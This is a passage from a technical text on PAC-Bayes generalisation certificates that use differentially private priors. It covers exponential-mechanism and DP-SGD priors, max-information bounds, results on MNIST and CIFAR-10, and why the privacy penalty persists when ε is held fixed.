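For 50,000 records and β = 0.05, this penalty is 0.006 at ε = 0.1 and 0.51 at ε = 1. A larger ε lets the prior move closer to good parameters, which lowers the KL divergence, but also raises the penalty. Dziugaite and Roy note that the best ε is often much less than 1.

They centred a Gaussian prior on parameters w drawn by an exponential mechanism, with probability proportional to exp(−t × training loss). If the loss lies between 0 and 4, as in their experiments, the mechanism is ε-differentially private with ε = 8t/n. With t = 1,000 and n = 50,000 training images, ε is 0.16 and the penalty is slightly above 0.01.

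Nobody knows how to draw exactly from this distribution for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy used a form of Langevin sampling that computes gradients on small batches, and as with the approximate samplers discussed earlier, its output need not satisfy pure privacy. They proved that the bound still holds, with an extra term, if the sampled parameters lie close enough to parameters that an exact sampler could have drawn. But they could not measure how close their sampler came, so the theorem does not guarantee that the bounds they computed are valid. None of these bounds fell below the observed test error, but as they acknowledge, this could mean either that the sampler was accurate enough or that the bounds were too loose to reveal its errors.

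On MNIST, a second round of sampling around the learned prior gave a test error of 0.12 and a bound of 0.21 at t = 3,000. Raising t to 100,000 halved the test error to 0.06, but the bound rose to 0.65. Estimates of the KL divergence become far too high for concentrated distributions, because random draws from the prior almost never land near the best parameters.

An earlier bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor gave 0.26 at t = 3,000 but was vacuous at t = 30,000, where the bound with a private prior still gave 0.35. For a given sample size, the earlier bound's penalty depends only on t, so it must be large enough for the bound to hold even on images with random labels. Networks sampled at large t overfit random labels heavily, although they generalise well on the true ones. The bound with a private prior can distinguish the two cases because it contains the actual KL divergence.

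### Certificates for DP-SGD

Lampert and colleagues replace the exponential mechanism with DP-SGD, an algorithm that a computer can run as the theorem describes it. This requires a max-information bound that doesn't assume pure privacy. If the Rényi divergence of order α between the outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most r, they prove that

I∞^β ≤ v + 2√(v·ln(2/β)) + ln(2/β)/(α − 1), where v = (n/8)·(r + ln(8/β)/(α − 1))².

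The quantity in the outer brackets takes the place of ε in the bound for pure privacy, so we can call it the effective ε. It resembles the formula for converting a Rényi limit into approximate privacy. The second term in the brackets is large when the order α is low, but r usually grows with α, so Lampert and colleagues try the orders from 2 to 5,000 and keep the best result. A second bound, n·(r + ln(1/β)/(α − 1)), is smaller when privacy is weak.

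In their experiments, DP-SGD first trains a network on the full training set, and the network's parameters become the centre of a Gaussian prior. Ordinary gradient descent on the same records then adjusts the mean and variances of Q to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The next table compares the results with those García-Pérez and colleagues obtained using priors fixed before seeing the data. All the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

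| Data and number of parameters | Training error, DP-SGD prior | Certified error, DP-SGD prior | Training error, fixed prior | Certified error, fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.104 | 0.325 |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | 0.534 | 0.716 | 0.591 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | 0.629 | 0.782 | – | None |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | 0.648 | 0.757 | – | None |

On MNIST, the DP-SGD prior leads to a higher training error than the fixed prior but a much better certificate. With the fixed prior, the numerator of the bound is about 8,200 nats for 60,000 images, almost all of it KL divergence. With the DP-SGD prior, the numerator is about 1,500 nats, of which 1,224 account for the prior's dependence on the data.

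For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the max-information is 757 nats, or 0.015 per image. Solving the formula for ε gives an effective value of about 0.31. The max-information is half of the penalty, and the other half is mostly KL divergence from the second stage.

The output of DP-SGD can also be certified on its own. If Q is the prior, the KL divergence is zero and only the max-information and the logarithm remain. For the largest network, this gives a certified error of 0.848 at a training error of 0.782, so most of the improvement from 0.848 to 0.757 comes from fitting the training images better in the second stage.

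Lampert and colleagues also tried DP-SGD with a single pass through MNIST, using each image in only one batch. They have a sharper max-information bound for this case, which uses the exact form of the noise, but the certified error was higher, at 0.273 instead of 0.233. Random batches give stronger privacy, because an observer doesn't know which steps used a given record, and they allow several passes through the data.

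### How much the certificates are worth

Unlike the 2018 figures, these certificates apply to the training procedure that actually ran. They also cover the search for good settings. Lampert and colleagues chose among up to 100 combinations of training settings and 10 prior variances, and divided the permitted failure probability among them, which adds at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats to the logarithmic term. The proof treats the noise as exactly Gaussian, so it does not cover the rounding problems described earlier.

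The certificates need no held-out data, but a held-out test is far better if the only goal is to know a network's error. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit 1.2 percentage points above the measured test error, with 95% confidence. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the certified error is 11 points above the training error. The certificate also applies only to a network drawn at random from Q, so a single network with fixed parameters could have a higher error.

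The privacy requirement itself makes the networks less accurate. In these experiments, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, so the noise vector for 13.2 million parameters has length about 3,600. The sum of the roughly 5,000 clipped gradients in a batch has length at most about 500. The networks still learn something because the noise points in a random direction at each step while the gradients point in partly similar directions, but the training error stays high.

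Weaker privacy, meaning a larger ε, would allow more accurate training, but the penalty grows with the square of ε. An effective ε of 2 is at the low end of common practice and makes the main term, ε²/8, equal to 0.5. The certified error would then be at least 39%, even for a network with no training errors. With an effective ε of 4, it would be at least 86%.

Lampert and colleagues warn practitioners not to read their results as guidance. The bounds hold for all data distributions and for every way of choosing a model from the data, so they are necessarily conservative. The general max-information bounds apply to private models of any size, but Lampert and colleagues computed certificates only for networks of up to 13.2 million parameters, which are small compared with modern language models with billions of parameters.

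### Why more data does not remove the penalty

Unlike most statistical bounds, the PAC-Bayes bound with a private prior still has some uncertainty however large the sample, if ε is fixed. The max-information is about nε²/8 for large n, and dividing by n leaves ε²/8, which is 0.011 per record at ε = 0.3. A network with a training error of 10% could then never have a certified error below about 15%, even with unlimited data and zero KL divergence.

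A better proof could not remove this penalty for every private algorithm, because in the earlier example with coin-flip labels, the exponential mechanism has a generalisation gap of about ε/8 for small ε, however many records there are. By Pinsker's inequality, a penalty of ε²/8 permits a gap of up to ε/4, only twice the gap in that example.

The penalty therefore vanishes only if ε falls as n grows, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also conclude for the standard bounds. Lampert and colleagues argue from their analysis that stronger privacy is a more promising way to get a guarantee than more data alone. More data can help indirectly, since a larger sample allows more noise without a loss of accuracy.

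ε can also change with the number of records n when the training settings stay fixed. For a given noise level, Abadi and colleagues show that the ε of DP-SGD over T steps grows in proportion to q√T, within a certain range of settings. If the batch size and the number of passes through the data stay the same, q falls as 1/n and T grows as n, so ε falls roughly as 1/√n. The total max-information then stays about constant, and the penalty per record shrinks as 1/n. With a single pass in separate batches, by contrast, the main term of the max-information is of order n/σ², so only more noise lowers the penalty per record.
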